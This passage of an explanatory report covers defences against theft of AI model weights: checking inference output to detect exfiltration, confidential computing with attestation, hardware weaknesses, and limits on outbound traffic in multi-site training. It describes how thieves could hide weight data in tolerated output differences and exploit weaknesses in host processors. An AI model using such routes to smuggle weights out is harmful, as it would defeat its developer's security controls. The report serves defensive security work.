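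Rinberg and colleagues tried this on problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not. With ten answers, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of them on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But much of the improvement came from the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the small model solved 7.9 percent when the large model answered its questions and 6.5 percent when it answered them itself. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it did better alone. The large model could also see the correct solution when it replied, which would not be possible with a real customer.

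They suggest a layered service in which the most capable model sends only such one-bit answers to a weaker model, which writes to the customer. This might suit a model that its developer would otherwise keep entirely internal, but customers who pay for the best model would mostly get the work of a weaker one.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

The developer can also check that the outgoing data really consists of the model's answers, because an intruder might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

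A model chooses each token partly at random, but computers generate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can repeat the calculation. A separate, trusted machine does this and compares the tokens the service sent with those the model should have chosen. If an intruder has altered the answer, some tokens will be very unlikely choices.

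Honest answers do not always match exactly, again because of rounding, so the check has to allow small differences, and a thief can hide data in them. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity available for hidden data, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

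In the illustration, about 58,000 simultaneous users would generate that much traffic. With a million users, the same check would lengthen the theft of a full copy from 83 minutes to about 12 days, and the theft of a copy a tenth the size from 8 minutes to a little over a day. Twelve days would give a security team time to respond, but the team would need another way to detect the intruder, because a leak slow enough to pass the check would not trigger its alarm.

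Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of writing them one by one. The trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, on separate hardware and software, so the company has one more place to guard. The check also reveals ordinary faults in the service, which gives the company a commercial reason to pay for it. It would not detect weights revealed through the model's normal behavior, because the trusted machine would calculate the same answer.

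### How confidential computing shuts out the host

Outbound limits and answer checks are for the case in which an intruder already controls the machines. Confidential computing tries to prevent such an intruder from reading the weights at all. RAND's experts disagreed about outbound limits but overwhelmingly supported this technology, although RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. It works in four steps:

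1. **Encrypted delivery.** The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the data center. The operator can store and move the file but cannot read it.
2. **Proof of identity and software.** The manufacturer has built a unique secret key into the chip. As the chip starts up, it records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads, then signs the record with a key that proves its identity. This signed statement is called an attestation.
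3. **Release of the key.** The developer's server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match approved software. If so, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
4. **Decryption inside the chip.** The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the host computer cannot read, runs the model and encrypts the answer before handing it back.

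In the last step, Thiergart and colleagues require the chip to block the host's access to its memory before it decrypts anything, and to finish encrypting the results before it restores that access. Otherwise the host could read the data while it is unencrypted.

With this arrangement, a cloud company can maintain a machine without being able to read the model on it. The developer still has to trust its own software, because an attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program has a flaw. RAND would therefore allow only audited code that can output nothing except the model's response. It would also have the chip generate the key to the weights and never release it, which is stricter than having the developer's server send the key.

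### Confidential computing in 2026

Gekker and colleagues report that by 2026 the major cloud companies and chipmakers were selling confidential computing. Microsoft and OpenAI were working together to use it for public services, as were Amazon and Anthropic. But Gekker and colleagues still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in everyday use.

One reason is that manufacturers have no common standard for attestation. A developer that uses several kinds of chip has to build and maintain a separate check for each. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it would have to verify proofs from at least three systems and keep track of the flaws in each. Engineers also need ways to monitor a service and investigate failures without looking inside the protected memory.

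The effect on performance is uncertain. Jain and colleagues estimate a delay of 10 to 20 percent, but this may not apply to a particular service, since Gekker and colleagues list thorough measurements across chips, models and workloads as work that still needs to be done.

The SL5 draft points to deeper problems in the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to protect their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights even if the accelerator had no flaws. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that an accelerator can protect its own memory without relying on the host's processor, but it is not a product that companies can buy in large quantities.

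The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks matters less in the developer's own building, where guards and the two-person rule can partly make up for it. These measures help much less when the machine belongs to a customer whose staff can open it in private. Grunewald and Brass-Gershovich think today's AI hardware is also poorly defended against attackers who work out secrets from its electrical or radio emissions. Chipmakers keep their designs confidential, so independent researchers have trouble finding out how serious the weakness is.

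Thiergart and colleagues published their assessment in March 2026, and chips change quickly. Their draft gives a buyer several things to look for in a newer accelerator:

- The accelerator, and not the host, decides who can read its memory.
- It refuses unsigned code even if an attacker controls the host.
- It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators, which matters because a large model does not fit on one chip.
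- It resists physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, including in the cores that do the arithmetic.

A "confidential computing" label does not settle any of these points, since Blackwell chips offer confidential computing too. The draft calls for companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

Outbound limits would still be necessary with better chips, because a single flaw can defeat confidential computing. The limit then determines how much a thief can take before someone intervenes. For a service with a million users, the limit alone would not delay a thief for long, so the service depends heavily on its chips and software. A small internal service could survive the failure of either defense for a while.

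### Why training at several sites conflicts with the enclave

The assumption about sizes fails when training is spread across several sites, because the weights themselves have to leave each site. If a one-terabyte model is updated every ten minutes, each site sends an average of 1.7 gigabytes a second to every other site, about a million times the limit in RAND's SL4 example.

Sending only the changes helps, but not enough. If each update's compressed changes take up about five gigabytes, as they did when Cursor trained its model with Fireworks AI, the SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month covers about ten updates. At one update every ten minutes, the allowance would run out in less than two hours.

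The SL5 draft therefore keeps each Weight Enclave in one building and uses encrypted disks for larger transfers. With one delivery a day, the copies at a second site would fall up to 144 updates behind. Moving the disks would be less dangerous than moving plutonium, because a thief can't use an encrypted disk without the key.

An encrypted network link would be much faster. The draft already allows such links between ordinary parts of the SL5 Network. But Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states, and they list this among their main open questions. If several devices can, they might relax the rule. A fast link would still give up the main advantage of an outbound limit, which is that the limit works even when the encryption fails.

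Inspecting the traffic instead is difficult. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the networks that connect accelerators in a training cluster have no points where security tools can examine the data. The traffic is also so heavy that the monitoring methods companies use elsewhere may be infeasible. Stopping a suspicious job to investigate is expensive because it leaves thousands of chips idle.

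A company could avoid these problems by training in a single building. The largest clusters already have hundreds of thousands of chips, and Beam's reinforcement learning used only about 10,500. The company would have to give up spare capacity elsewhere, such as the second data center that ByteDance uses for some of its rollouts.

Even then, a lot of data would have to leave the enclave, because the sandboxes where Beam carried out its tasks ran on separate machines. If Beam's inference GPUs, of which there were at least 8,400, generated text at the speed LMSYS measured, they would produce about 94 megabytes a second, as much as 470,000 users receive in the illustration. Most of that text might be reasoning that can stay inside, but even if the sandboxes needed only a twentieth of it, the flow would be more than twice that of 10,000 users.

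Moving the sandboxes into the enclave would save outbound capacity, but sandboxes run programs the model has just written, and the enclave's machines can run only code that the developer has tested and signed. The draft puts such experiments outside the enclave but still on the isolated SL5 Network, so a thief who got the weights that far would still have to get them out of that network. A company that trains its models this way must either raise the enclave's outbound limit or train more slowly.
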